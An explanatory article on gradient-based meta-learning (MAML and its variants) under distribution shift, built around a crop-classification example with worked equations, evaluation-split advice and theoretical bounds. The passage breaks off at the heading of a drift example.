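# Few-shot meta-learning under distribution shift: does gradient-based adaptation hold up in new periods and regions?

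## What few-shot learning and distribution shift are

Few-shot learning means fitting a model to a new task from a handful of labelled examples. Meta-learning is a family of methods for doing this, in which a developer trains one model on many small tasks so that it can then learn a new one from very little data. Gradient-based methods fit the model to the new task by taking a few gradient steps, which are small changes to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) in the direction that most quickly lowers the error on the labelled examples. The best-known gradient-based method is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning).

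Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It often makes models less accurate, and the usual fix, collecting many new labels and retraining, is slow and expensive. Meta-learning looks like a cheaper fix. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) reason in *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* that if we treat data from different distributions as distinct but related tasks, a model that adapts quickly from task to task should also adapt quickly to new conditions.

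### A crop classifier with twenty labelled fields

Suppose an agricultural agency wants to know which crop grows in every field of a district. Satellites photograph each field many times during the season, and a classifier predicts the crop from those images. The images cost little, but labels are hard to get because someone has to visit the field or get a declaration from the farmer. The agency has plenty of labels from past years in some districts. It now has to map a new district, or a familiar one in a new year, and can afford to label five fields each of wheat, barley, maize and rapeseed.

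One district in one year is a *task*. The twenty labelled fields are its *support set*, the examples on which the model adapts. The *query set* consists of other fields from the same district and year, used to score the adapted model. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), which introduced MAML, follows the usual naming, in which a classification task with N classes and K labelled examples of each is *N-way K-shot* and has NK support examples. The agency's problem is 4-way 5-shot. Meta-training uses many such tasks from the archive, with the query error on each as the training signal. The developer holds out some tasks, the *meta-test tasks*, to measure adaptation.

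*Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) defines a task slightly more abstractly, as a probability distribution over pairs of support and query sets. In practice, another visit to the same district would have produced a different twenty fields, and with so few examples the score can depend a good deal on which fields the agency happened to label.

The agency could use the twenty fields in simpler ways. It could start from random parameters and train a model on those fields alone (*training from scratch*). Or it could train a single model on all its old labelled fields, ignoring which district each came from (*ordinary pre-training*), and then continue training that model on the twenty new fields (*fine-tuning*). *Meta-learning For Few-Shot Time Series Crop Type Classification* (Reuss, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025) compares both alternatives with MAML and related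 methods on farmers' declarations from Estonia, Latvia and Portugal. This comparison is needed because every method may lose accuracy under shift, so a loss alone doesn't show that meta-learning has failed. The useful measure is how much accuracy each method loses when given the same twenty labels.

### Three ways the data can change

Write x for a field's images and y for its crop. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that a field drawn from the district has those images and that crop. It factorises in two ways:

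p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes which images occur, p(y) how common each crop is, p(y | x) how likely each crop is given the images, and p(x | y) what each crop looks like. A classifier estimates p(y | x). The standard types of shift differ in which of these distributions changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x) stays fixed. The new district might have many small hillside fields that were rare in the archive. The probability of each crop given a series of images is the same as before, but the model has trained on few images like these.

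In *label shift*, the class frequencies change while each crop keeps its appearance. Crop shares vary widely from place to place. In the European data in *DirPA* (Reuss, Gikalo and Körner, 2026), excluding grassland, maize is the largest class in the German state of Lower Saxony, with 22% of the parcels, while woodland and vineyards are the largest in Austria, with 13% each. An invented example shows why this hurts a classifier. Suppose 80% of wheat fields and 20% of barley fields are green by 1 April. Where the two crops are equally common, a green field is wheat with probability 0.8. Where only one field in ten is wheat and the rest are barley, the probability is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.31, so the best guess becomes barley even though both crops look the same as before.

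Few-shot learning has a version of this problem built in. A support set with five fields per crop is balanced, but on real farmland a few crops cover most of the area and dozens of others are rare. The support set therefore shows the model what each crop looks like but not how common it is.

The third type, *concept shift*, is a change in p(y | x), so that the same images now indicate a different crop. A warm winter can cause it. Lauber, Turkoglu and colleagues (2026) report in *SwissCrop25*, a dataset of Swiss fields from 2019 to 2025, that accumulated warmth by 1 April 2024 was 53% above normal and that winter wheat greened early. If barley normally greens before wheat, a field that would have looked like barley in an ordinary April may now be wheat. Strictly, p(x | y), the look of wheat on a given date, changed first in this example. That also counts as concept shift if the crop shares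 stay the same, according to the taxonomy in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), as restated in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022).

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because p(y | x) is what a classifier estimates. Pure concept shift is also hard to detect. Since p(x) does not change, the new season's unlabelled images have the same distribution as the old ones, and the shift is detectable only from labels. This is the best argument for a method that makes good use of twenty labelled fields.

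Real data rarely show only one type of shift. Kluger, Wang and Lobell (2021), in *Two Shifts for Crop Mapping*, deal with crop shares and satellite features that both change between regions. Whether a change counts as concept shift or covariate shift also depends on what the developer includes in x. If x includes the warmth accumulated since January, a field that is green early in a warm year is an unusual input, and part of the concept shift becomes covariate shift. Lauber and colleagues tried something similar by giving two models the accumulated warmth at the time of each image, to mark its position in the season. Averaged over five test years, one model's score (mean overlap between predicted and true area, with each crop counting equally) rose from 37.4% to 48.1%, while the other's rose by only about one point. The hardest year was still 2024.

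### Shift between tasks and shift of the whole population

Everything so far compares one data distribution with another. Meta-learning adds a level because it involves many tasks, each with its own p(x, y).

At the lower level, tasks differ from one another but all come from one stable population. Some districts are higher, some are wetter, and some grow mostly maize. Meta-learning is designed to learn from this kind of variation. Finn and colleagues sample their training tasks from a distribution over tasks, p(T), and after training they sample new tasks from the same p(T). In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) similarly assumes an "environment" of related tasks and proves a guarantee for novel tasks from that environment. Myren and colleagues add that tasks must differ enough that a model for one does badly on another, yet share enough structure for some learning to transfer.

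At the upper level, the population of tasks changes. Setlur and colleagues write P_tr for the distribution of training tasks and P_te for the distribution of test tasks, and call an evaluation in-distribution when the two are equal and out-of-distribution when they are not. A difference between them is a *task-distribution shift*. A toy experiment in *Towards Automated Knowledge Integration From Human-Interpretable Representations* (2024) illustrates both levels. Each simulated task has its own value of a parameter b, which follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and mean 3 and the same standard deviation in testing. A single task with b = 3 would not be unusual in training, but the population has still shifted. A model without knowledge of b did worse the further b lay outside the training range.

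For the agency, the lower level is a randomly chosen district that it left out of its archive for 2019 to 2023. The upper level is the whole country in 2024, when every district had the same warm winter. Meta-training selected parameters that can be adapted with five fields per crop to the usual differences between districts, such as altitude or soil. It did not select them for adapting to an April in which wheat looks like barley, though five fields might still be enough if the correction resembles one that the archive already required. In the neighbouring field where meta-learning trains policies for acting rather than classifiers, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) write in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* that such policies are often effective only on the exact task distribution used in training.

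A task-distribution shift need not involve time. Setlur and colleagues point out that the popular image benchmarks already have one, because their test tasks use object classes that never occur in the training tasks. A good result on these benchmarks is evidence that a method can handle new kinds of objects, but whether it can also handle next year's data is an open question.

### Why a new year differs from a new region

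A *temporal shift* is a change in the data over time. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of such changes, uses the term in this sense. A new year differs from a new region because nobody can sample next year's fields, while the region already exists. Before it trains anything, the agency can download images of a new district, look up official crop statistics, or send someone to label a few fields and add the district to the meta-training tasks. Kluger and colleagues, for example, use a region's aggregate crop statistics to correct a classifier from elsewhere. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, makes uncertainty about the future the core assumption of the problem, and observes that most methods are built on the unstated assumption that the next data will come from the same source as the latest.

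The archive also has less data on differences between years than its size suggests. A hundred districts over five years make 500 tasks, but districts in the same year share much of their weather, so for comparing years the agency has something closer to five observations. Many archives cover fewer years. Of the eleven earlier crop datasets that Lauber and colleagues list, five cover a single season and only two cover more than two seasons.

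Time also has an order, and changes can follow one another in different patterns. Žliobaitė distinguishes four:

- A sudden drift replaces one source of data with another at a stroke. A new subsidy rule could change what farmers plant from one year to the next.
- In a gradual drift the old and the new source are both active for a while and the new one takes over, as when farmers switch to another wheat variety over several seasons.
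- An incremental drift passes through many small steps, each hard to notice. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the slow effect of a changing climate on agriculture as an example.
- A recurring drift brings back an earlier state at an uncertain time, such as a drought year resembling one already in the archive.

Žliobaitė counts seasonal change as drift only when its timing is uncertain, because a designer who knows the calendar can allow for strictly periodic seasonality. Žliobaitė's example is ice cream, which sells every summer but peaks earlier or later depending on the weather. Crops follow the same pattern. For few-shot adaptation, a recurring state is probably the easiest pattern to handle, because the archive contains similar tasks, and a steady trend the hardest, because each new year lies a little outside everything before it.

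### Random and chronological splits

Developers estimate how a model will do on new data by testing it on data held back from training. The most common method is a random split, say 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing. If the agency pools its labelled fields from 2019 to 2023 and splits them at random, both sets will contain fields from every year. The model then trains on fields that had the same warm spring as the test fields, and often on their neighbours. The score therefore measures how well the model predicts for other fields in the years it was trained on.

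*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with records taken once a second aboard a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Under a random split, nearly every test record has its immediate neighbours in time in the training set. All six models had similar training and test scores under this split, which would normally reassure a developer. When the models were trained on the earliest 80% of the records and tested on the last 20%, the training and test scores of the tree-based models diverged, and the ranking of the two families of models reversed. *TabReD* (2024) found a similar but milder change in tables of business data, where the lead of XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, shrank on test data from a later time. Its random and time-based splits were the same size, so the amount of training data cannot explain the difference.

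The size of the error varies. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use* (2026) tested three models that predict clicks on advertisements. Compared with testing on the nearest later day, a random split overstated the models' ability to rank clicks above non-clicks by about 0.014, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a second start date, the difference was below 0.001 in either direction. A random split is therefore sometimes harmless, but its score alone is not enough to tell when.

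Splitting the same data more carefully does not solve the problem. In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) simulated a survey in the French department of Vaucluse that mostly labelled low-lying fields. Because a public register lists the crop of every declared parcel there, they could calculate the true score for the whole area, which was 0.769. Random splits of the survey's labels gave 0.903. Holding out blocks of land five kilometres wide, a standard precaution against testing on neighbours, still gave 0.887. The labels included almost no high ground, so no way of splitting them could adequately test the model there. The same limit applies more strictly to time, because an archive contains no data at all from future years.

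A *chronological split* puts all test data later than all training data, so that the latest part of the archive stands in for the future. In few-shot work the split has to fall between tasks, with every task used for meta-training or for choosing settings, such as the number of gradient steps, coming from before the test period. The support set still comes from the test period, because the aim is to adapt with a few new labels, but those labels must be available before the predictions are due. If the agency needs a map in June, it can't use fields labeled in August. A single split also gives only one sample of the future, as the two start dates in the advertising data show, so several splits at different dates are better.

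Some designs look chronological but train on data from after the test period. Lauber and colleagues hold out one year at a time, use the year before it to choose settings, and train on all the rest. When 2021 is the test year, four of the five training years come after it. Only the round that tests on 2025 trains entirely on the past. All three of their main models got their best score in that round, by the same measure of overlap, so training on later years did not obviously inflate scores in the other rounds. The weather of the test year may have mattered more.

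## How MAML and its variants learn a starting point

When the agency fits its classifier to a new district, the result depends heavily on the *initialisation*, the parameter values before the first gradient step. Twenty labelled fields cannot determine the many thousands of parameters in a neural network, so after a few steps, most of what separates wheat from barley in the model still comes from the initialisation.

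Like ordinary pre-training, MAML learns an initialisation from the archive, but it minimises the error after a small adaptation to each task rather than before any adaptation. Finn and colleagues describe this as training a model to be easy to fine-tune.

### The inner and outer loops

Write θ for the full list of parameters. L_support(θ) is the loss on a task's support set, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and L_query(θ) is the loss on its query set. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. One round of meta-training has four steps:

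1. Sample a few tasks from the archive, for example four districts, each in one year.
2. For each task, start at θ and take a gradient step on the support set: θ' = θ − α∇L_support(θ). The number α is the inner step size.
3. Score each task's adapted parameters θ' on its query set, which gives L_query(θ').
4. Add up the query losses and move θ to reduce the sum: θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σ L_query(θ'), where β is the outer step size.

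Step 2 is the *inner loop*, which may contain several gradient steps. The *outer loop* repeats the whole round with new tasks to improve θ. The developer discards the adapted parameters after each round and keeps only θ. After meta-training, the agency runs only step 2, on its twenty new fields, and maps the district with the resulting θ'.

The separate query set matters because an outer loop that scored θ' on the inner loop's fields would favour starting points from which a model quickly memorises five fields per crop, even if it then got the rest of the district wrong. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, liken the arrangement to cross-validation. Using a simplified version of MAML on handwritten characters, they found that accuracy dropped significantly when the outer update's examples overlapped with the inner loop's.

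### Where the extra factor comes from

Step 4 needs the gradient of the query loss with respect to θ, but that loss depends on θ only through θ'. A small change in θ affects θ' in two ways. It moves the point where the inner step starts, and it changes the step itself, because the support loss has a slightly different slope at the new point. Differentiating θ' = θ − α∇L_support(θ) gives one term for each effect:

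∂θ'/∂θ = I − α∇²L_support(θ)

Here I is the identity matrix and ∇²L_support(θ) is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. It describes the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the slopes change as the parameters change. By the chain rule, the outer gradient for one task is

∇_θ L_query(θ') = (I − α∇²L_support(θ)) ∇L_query(θ')

The last term is an ordinary gradient at the adapted parameters and shows how θ' should change. The factor in front of it converts this into a change in θ. If α is small enough, the factor is smallest in directions where the support loss curves steeply. The inner step removes most of the error in those directions, so the starting value matters little. In flat directions, the factor is close to 1 and the inner step barely changes the parameters, so the starting value must already be nearly right.

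With several inner steps, the formula contains one such factor for each step, evaluated at that step's starting parameters. These factors make MAML computationally demanding. Software never has to build the Hessian, which would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, because an extra backward pass through the network gives the product of the Hessian and a gradient. But it does have to keep every inner step in memory until the outer update. According to *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Jaeger Mountain and colleagues, 2026), time and memory both grow in proportion to the number of inner steps. This is manageable for five steps but much less so for hundreds.

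### A worked example with two tasks

A model with a single parameter θ shows how MAML and ordinary pre-training differ. Let each task have the loss ½a(θ − c)², where c is the best parameter value for the task and a is the curvature. For simplicity, the support and query losses are the same function. Task 1 has a = 1 and c = 0, and task 2 has a = 3 and c = 4. The inner step size is α = 0.2.

The gradient of the loss is a(θ − c), so one inner step gives

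θ' − c = (1 − αa)(θ − c)

For task 1 the multiplier is 0.8, so a step covers 20% of the distance to the best value. For task 2 it is 0.4, so a step covers 60%.

Ordinary pre-training minimises the summed loss before any adaptation. The two gradients cancel where θ + 3(θ − 4) = 0, at θ = 3. This is much closer to task 2's optimum because task 2's loss rises more steeply with distance.

MAML minimises the summed loss after the step. The gradient at θ' is a(1 − αa)(θ − c), and MAML multiplies it by (1 − αa) to get each task's outer gradient, a(1 − αa)²(θ − c). This is 0.64θ for task 1 and 0.48(θ − 4) for task 2, and the two sum to zero at θ = 1.92/1.12, or about 1.71. Task 2's steepness now counts for less because it also helps the model recover quickly from a bad start. The best starting point therefore moves towards the task on which the model learns slowly.

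Before adaptation, the summed loss is 6.0 at the pre-trained value and 9.3 at MAML's. After one step, it is 3.12 at the pre-trained value and 2.19 at MAML's. MAML sacrifices accuracy before adaptation to improve it afterwards. If the agency's new labels arrive too late to adapt the model for the June map, the agency would do better with the pre-trained model.

The starting point also depends on how many inner steps the developer plans for. With two steps instead of one, the same calculation puts MAML's optimum at about 0.63, even closer to the slow task.

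Two initialisations of a neural network can make nearly the same predictions and still adapt very differently. Nichol and colleagues show this with sine waves, where each task is to predict a wave of random height and phase from a few of its points. Averaged over all phases, the waves cancel out, so a model trained on all of them together learns to predict zero everywhere. A MAML model also predicts roughly zero before adaptation, but its internal features let it get close to the right wave after training on ten points.

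Finn and colleagues had run a similar test with a narrower range of phases. After fine-tuning on five points, their pre-trained network could not recover the wave, even with a tuned step size. The MAML network could, and it inferred the other half of the wave even when all five points lay in one half of the input range. It also kept improving with further gradient steps, although it was meta-trained with only one. The test waves had the same ranges of height and phase as the training waves, so the experiment shows what MAML can do when the task population does not change.

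### FOMAML and Reptile: cheaper outer updates

*FOMAML*, or first-order MAML, leaves out the Hessian. The inner loop is unchanged, but the outer update uses ∇L_query(θ') alone, as if the factor in front of it were the identity matrix. Finn and colleagues, who introduced this shortcut along with MAML, found that it made network computation about 33% faster. Memory use no longer grows with the number of inner steps. Developers still choose FOMAML for this reason, as in *TMAML* (2026), a forecasting method that uses it for meta-training.

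In the two-task example, FOMAML drops one of the two factors (1 − αa). The gradients become 0.8θ and 1.2(θ − 4), which sum to zero at θ = 2.4, between the pre-trained value and MAML's 1.71. More training would not bring FOMAML closer to MAML's value. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) makes the same point in general terms and calls FOMAML's bias irreducible.

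Zhang and colleagues calculate how large the error in the outer gradient can get. For a convex support loss (one that curves upwards everywhere) with curvature of at most H, and a step size no larger than 1/H, the error after m inner steps is at most

1 − (1 − αH)^m

times the length of the query gradient. With αH = 0.25 and five steps, this comes to 76%. The figure is a worst case, in which the loss has the maximum curvature in every direction. Real networks may be far from it. Finn and colleagues suggest that the networks they used are almost linear over short distances, so that the missing second derivatives are mostly close to zero.

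*Reptile*, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, has a simpler outer update. The developer trains on one task for several steps, which takes the parameters from θ to θ̃, and then moves the initialisation part of the way there:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

In Reptile, the number ε, between 0 and 1, sets how far the starting point moves toward the weights adapted to a task. Reptile needs no second derivatives. It also needs no query set during meta-training, so the inner loop can use every labelled example in a task, which helps when a district has few labels.

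With a single inner step, Reptile is the same as ordinary pre-training, because the average move is then a gradient step on the average loss. With more steps, the two differ. In the two-task example, two inner steps put Reptile's starting point at 2.8. As the number of steps grows, each task's θ̃ approaches its own best value, 0 or 4, and the starting point approaches their midpoint, 2. Nichol and colleagues argue informally that Reptile also settles near the solutions of all the tasks, in Euclidean distance, in more general cases.

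| Method | Starting value of θ | Summed loss before adaptation | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | 3.00 | 6.00 | 3.12 |
| Reptile, two inner steps | 2.80 | 6.08 | 2.85 |
| FOMAML | 2.40 | 6.72 | 2.46 |
| Reptile, very many inner steps | 2.00 | 8.00 | 2.24 |
| MAML | 1.71 | 9.31 | 2.19 |

MAML has the lowest loss after one step by construction, since this is the quantity it minimises.

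Nichol and colleagues also explain more carefully why the shortcuts work. They expand the updates for small step sizes and find that all three methods move the starting point to lower the average loss over tasks, as in ordinary pre-training, and to align gradients from different batches of the same task. When these gradients point in similar directions, a step computed on some of a district's fields also helps on its other fields. For the same number of batches, MAML puts twice as much weight on this alignment, relative to the average loss, as FOMAML does, and FOMAML twice as much as Reptile. The weight also grows with the step size and the number of steps, though the expansion is accurate only while the product of the two is small.

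This analysis implies that ordinary training by gradient descent should produce some of the same agreement without an outer loop, because it also takes steps on one batch after another. Nichol and colleagues concluded that pre-training on all tasks together and then fine-tuning would probably remain a strong competitor to meta-learning.

### ANIL: adapting only the last layer

FOMAML and Reptile simplify the outer update. *ANIL*, short for "almost no inner loop", simplifies the inner one. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, divide the network into a body, which turns the input into features, and a head, the final layer that turns features into class scores. ANIL's inner loop changes only the head:

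θ'_head = θ_head − α∇_head L_support(θ), θ'_body = θ_body

One variant of MAML adapts only the network's head to each new task, though the outer loop still trains both the head and the body. This variant is based on the observation that a MAML-trained network did almost as well on new tasks when its body stayed frozen. The head still has to change because the first output may stand for wheat in one task and vineyards in the next.

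On average, each training round was 1.7 times as fast with ANIL as with MAML, and each adaptation to a new task was 4.1 times as fast. The two methods had similar accuracy. On 5-way tasks from MiniImagenet, a standard set of small photographs, ANIL scored 46.7% with one example per class and 61.5% with five, while MAML scored 46.9% and 63.1%. ANIL was slightly more accurate on 20-way tasks with handwritten characters.

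ANIL saves computation by adapting only the head, but this limits what the agency can adjust. Adapting the head can change how strongly early greening counts as evidence for wheat, which may be enough for a warm spring. But if telling the two crops apart in the new year requires a feature that the body never learned to extract, ANIL cannot learn that feature from twenty fields. MAML can also change the body, though five examples per crop may not be enough to change it usefully.

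### TIML: a starting point that depends on the task

MAML, FOMAML, Reptile and ANIL all give every task the same initialisation. In *task-informed meta-learning* (TIML), the initialisation depends on what the developer knows about a task before seeing any labels. Tseng, Kerner and Rolnick (2022) designed TIML for agriculture, where one can infer a good deal about a district's farming from its location. They point out that maize in Kenya looks more like maize in Mali than like maize in France.

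For crop classification, they describe each task with 13 numbers. Three encode latitude and longitude as a point on a sphere, so that places on either side of the 180th meridian come out close together. The other ten encode the category of crop that the model has to recognise. A second network, the task encoder, turns these numbers into two lists, γ and δ, for each hidden layer that it adjusts. If h is the layer's output, the next layer receives

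h_out = γ ⊙ h + δ

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The encoder can in this way strengthen, weaken or shift individual features. Its output stays fixed while the inner loop adapts the main network to the support set, and the outer loop trains the encoder and the initialisation together.

Tseng and colleagues added a rule, which they call forgetfulness, that removes a task from meta-training once the model has scored above a threshold on it for a run of consecutive training passes. About two thirds of their data was labelled only "crop" or "non-crop", so many training tasks were nearly identical, and the model tended to memorise them and do worse on rarer ones.

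Unlike MAML, TIML requires training an extra network and needs descriptive data for every task. Those data also have to be informative. When Reuss and colleagues used the coordinates of individual fields and left out the crop categories, they saw no improvement over MAML in Europe. The encoder also can't account for changes in weather between years, because a district has the same coordinates in 2023 and 2024 and so gets the same adjustment. A developer could add the season's temperature to the description, but the archive covers few seasons for the encoder to learn from.

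### The original image results

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on two standard image collections. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. MiniImagenet contains photographs of 100 classes of object, split into 64 for training, 12 for validation and 24 for testing. The test tasks used classes that were not used in training.

On 5-way MiniImagenet tasks, where guessing gives 20%, MAML reached 48.7% with one example per class and 63.1% with five. In earlier work, ordinary fine-tuning of a pre-trained network had scored 28.9% and 49.8%, and the best meta-learning results were 43.6% and 60.6%. On 5-way Omniglot tasks, MAML scored 98.7% and 99.9%, leaving little room for improvement. FOMAML did about as well as MAML on MiniImagenet, at 48.1% and 63.2%.

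These results made MAML well known, but the distribution shift was mild because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. In Omniglot, Finn and colleagues chose the training characters at random without regard to alphabet, so a test character could come from an alphabet the model had trained on.

The scoring method also affected the results, because MAML classified all of a task's test images together and a layer that rescales the data using batch averages let information pass between them. Nichol and colleagues found that classifying the test images together raised Reptile's MiniImagenet accuracy from 47.1% to 50.0% with one example per class, and from 62.7% to 66.0% with five. This gain of about three points is larger than most of the differences between MAML, FOMAML and Reptile. An agency could also classify a district's fields together, but the district's crop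 shares would be uneven, unlike the benchmark's classes.

MAML and FOMAML may perform almost equally well only when trained for long enough. Zhang and colleagues repeated the MiniImagenet test with the original settings but stopped every method after 20,000 rounds. With one example per class, MAML scored 46.5%, FOMAML 44.6% and Reptile 42.1%. With five, the scores were 64.2%, 63.0% and 61.1%. They attribute the gaps to errors in the approximate gradients, which slow training. A developer who picks FOMAML to save computing time may therefore lose some of that saving to extra rounds.

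### Where MAML stands now

*Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) divides meta-learning methods into three broad families: optimisation-based, metric-based and model-based. Optimisation-based methods, including MAML, adapt by gradient steps. Metric-based methods learn a space in which examples of the same class lie close together, then classify a new field by its distance from the labelled ones. Model-based methods keep the parameters fixed after training and adapt through the model's internal state as it processes the new task's data. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can do this using examples in its input.

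Research has largely moved to transformers and large pre-trained models. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) trace that shift in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* and treat MAML as the foundational gradient-based method. They find that many applied projects still rely on it, in medicine, biomass energy and bearing fault diagnosis, because it is simple and needs little data. They argue that a large general model is often more than is needed for narrow problems on small devices.

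MAML did worse than a recurrent network and a transformer on unfamiliar tasks in one comparison, where simulated robots had to learn to run at a given speed. On tasks from outside the training distribution, MAML scored between −400 and −500, the recurrent network about −150 and the transformer about −100, where scores closer to zero are better. The shift doesn't account for the whole gap, because MAML also scored lower on familiar tasks, at about −150 compared with about −25 for the alternatives. The robots also learned from rewards, which is a different problem from learning to label fields.

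*Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* cites evidence that simply fine-tuning a large pre-trained model on the support set, or training only a new final layer for it, often beats meta-learning. This fits what Nichol and colleagues expected in 2018. MAML is also harder to set up. Reuss and colleagues found that meta-learning took longer to train than ordinary pre-training and needed more tuning, partly because the inner and outer step sizes interact in complicated ways.

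Hoppmann and Scholz also point out that MAML assumes the best parameters for different tasks lie close enough together for a few gradient steps to reach each of them from one starting point. This assumption matters for new years and regions, and they consider it a strong one for networks with many parameters.

In the two-task example, next year might bring a task with a = 1 and c = 6, beyond both of the old optima. After one step, the loss would be 5.88 from MAML's starting point and 2.88 from the pre-trained one. If the new optimum were at −2 instead, MAML would do better, with a loss of 4.41 against 8.00. Which method copes better with a shift therefore depends on where the new tasks lie relative to the old ones, and MAML's training objective contains no information about that.

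## What theory says when new tasks differ from training tasks

In the two-task example, whether MAML or ordinary pre-training performed better on a new task depended on where that task lay. Most theoretical work avoids this problem by assuming that training and test tasks are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, p(T). Hoppmann and Scholz still define meta-learning this way in their 2026 survey. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020), which studies source and target tasks from different populations, calls the shared distribution a key assumption of the standard formulation.

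### What a guarantee promises under a fixed distribution

Baxter proved an early guarantee of this kind. A learner samples a number of tasks from the environment and some examples from each, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then chooses a set of candidate models, such as all the classifiers that one can build on a particular set of features. If there are enough tasks and examples, then with high probability

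expected loss on new tasks ≤ average loss on training tasks + ε

where each side uses the best model in the set for each task. Finding a good model for a new task then usually takes fewer examples than it would without the earlier tasks, because the learner has fewer candidates to choose between.

The guarantee applies to the average loss across new tasks. Baxter notes that it limits how common very bad results can be but does not rule them out. If the right-hand side is 0.05, at most one new task in ten can have a loss of 0.5 or more, but for the agency those tasks might include every mountain district.

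The theorem's condition also calls for about 130,000 tasks for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, even in the simplest possible case. Baxter's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a method may do well with far fewer. But the agency has only 500 tasks, and they aren't independent.

Defining the population as all districts in all years, including future ones, does not save the assumption, because the archive covers only five years and so is not a random sample from that population. Theorists who study tasks arriving in sequence drop the fixed distribution and instead bound regret, the total loss in excess of that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

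### A bound for a task outside the archive

Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, analyse MAML with a single inner step. Their archive has m tasks, each with n examples for the inner loop and another n for the outer loop. Write F_i(θ) for the expected loss on task i after one gradient step from θ on K fresh examples, and F(θ) for the average over the m tasks. The main assumptions are:

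- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and has a single minimum.
- The slope of the loss is at most G, its curvature is at most L, and the curvature changes smoothly.
- The loss itself is at most M.
- The inner step size α is small, and in particular no larger than 1/(2L).

In the first case, the test task is one of the m training tasks, each with n examples, but the test examples are new. The loss of MAML's solution exceeds the best achievable loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/(mn), so more tasks and more examples per task both help. For the agency, this case covers new fields in a district and year already in the archive.

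For a task outside the archive, with data distribution p_new, Fallah and colleagues prove that every starting point θ satisfies

|F_new(θ) − F(θ)| ≤ 4αG² · (1/m) Σ TV(p_new, p_i) + (M + 2αG²) · TV(p_new, p̄)

Here p_i is the data distribution of training task i, and p̄ is the equally weighted mixture of the m task distributions. TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

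The part with 4αG² accounts for the support set. To derive it, Fallah and colleagues pair each of the K support examples from the new task with one from an old task so that the two are identical as often as possible, which means they differ with probability TV(p_new, p_i). A pair that differs changes the average gradient by at most 2G/K, so K cancels out and the K pairs together change it by at most 2G · TV in expectation. The gradient step multiplies this change by α. The slope of the loss at the adapted parameters is at most 2G, so the expected change in loss is at most 4αG² · TV.

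The term with M + 2αG² covers the query set. Even if adaptation gave the same parameters as before, the model would have to classify different fields. The loss after the adaptation step is at most M + 2αG², and the distance to the pooled archive limits how much of that maximum the change of fields can add.

With α = 0.1, G = 1 and M = 1, distances of 0.1 give a bound of 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, and distances of 0.5 give 0.8. Neither collecting more fields from the old districts nor labelling more fields in the new one reduces the bound. Adding old tasks helps only if they bring the archive closer to the new task.

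A small simulation by Fallah and colleagues is consistent with this. They used linear regression with ten inputs, five support examples and a step size of 0.1. When the new task resembled the training tasks, the error on the new task fell as the number of training tasks grew but hardly changed with the number of examples in each. They then made a less similar task by reversing the sign of the relationship, so inputs that had raised the output now lowered it. Under this concept shift, the error stayed high however many training tasks or examples they added.

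Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming convexity. Liu's bound also has a mismatch term that does not shrink with more data, here based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Liu also considers training on a broad population and testing on a narrow part of it, where adding training tasks with little relation to the narrow part can make the bound worse.

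### What the bound cannot tell a practitioner

The agency can't calculate the bound in advance because it doesn't know the distribution of next year's fields. Even after that year, twenty labelled fields are far too few to estimate the total variation distance between distributions of long satellite image series.

The distance also tends to be close to its maximum for data of this kind. If one normally distributed measurement shifts by half a standard deviation, the total variation distance is about 0.20. If a hundred independent measurements all shift by that much, it is about 0.99. When the distance is near 1, the bound is uninformative, because its query part alone is about as large as the largest possible difference in loss. A large distance also doesn't mean that adaptation will fail. A cloudier season that leaves every crop easy to recognise could produce the same distance as one in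 which wheat looks like barley.

The inequality applies to every starting point θ, including a pre-trained one, so it doesn't show whether MAML will beat ordinary pre-training or training from scratch on the new task.

The convexity assumption excludes ordinary neural networks. Fallah and colleagues explain that without convexity, their technique for the 1/(mn) result would need outer steps so small that training could take exponentially long.

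### A worked example of drift

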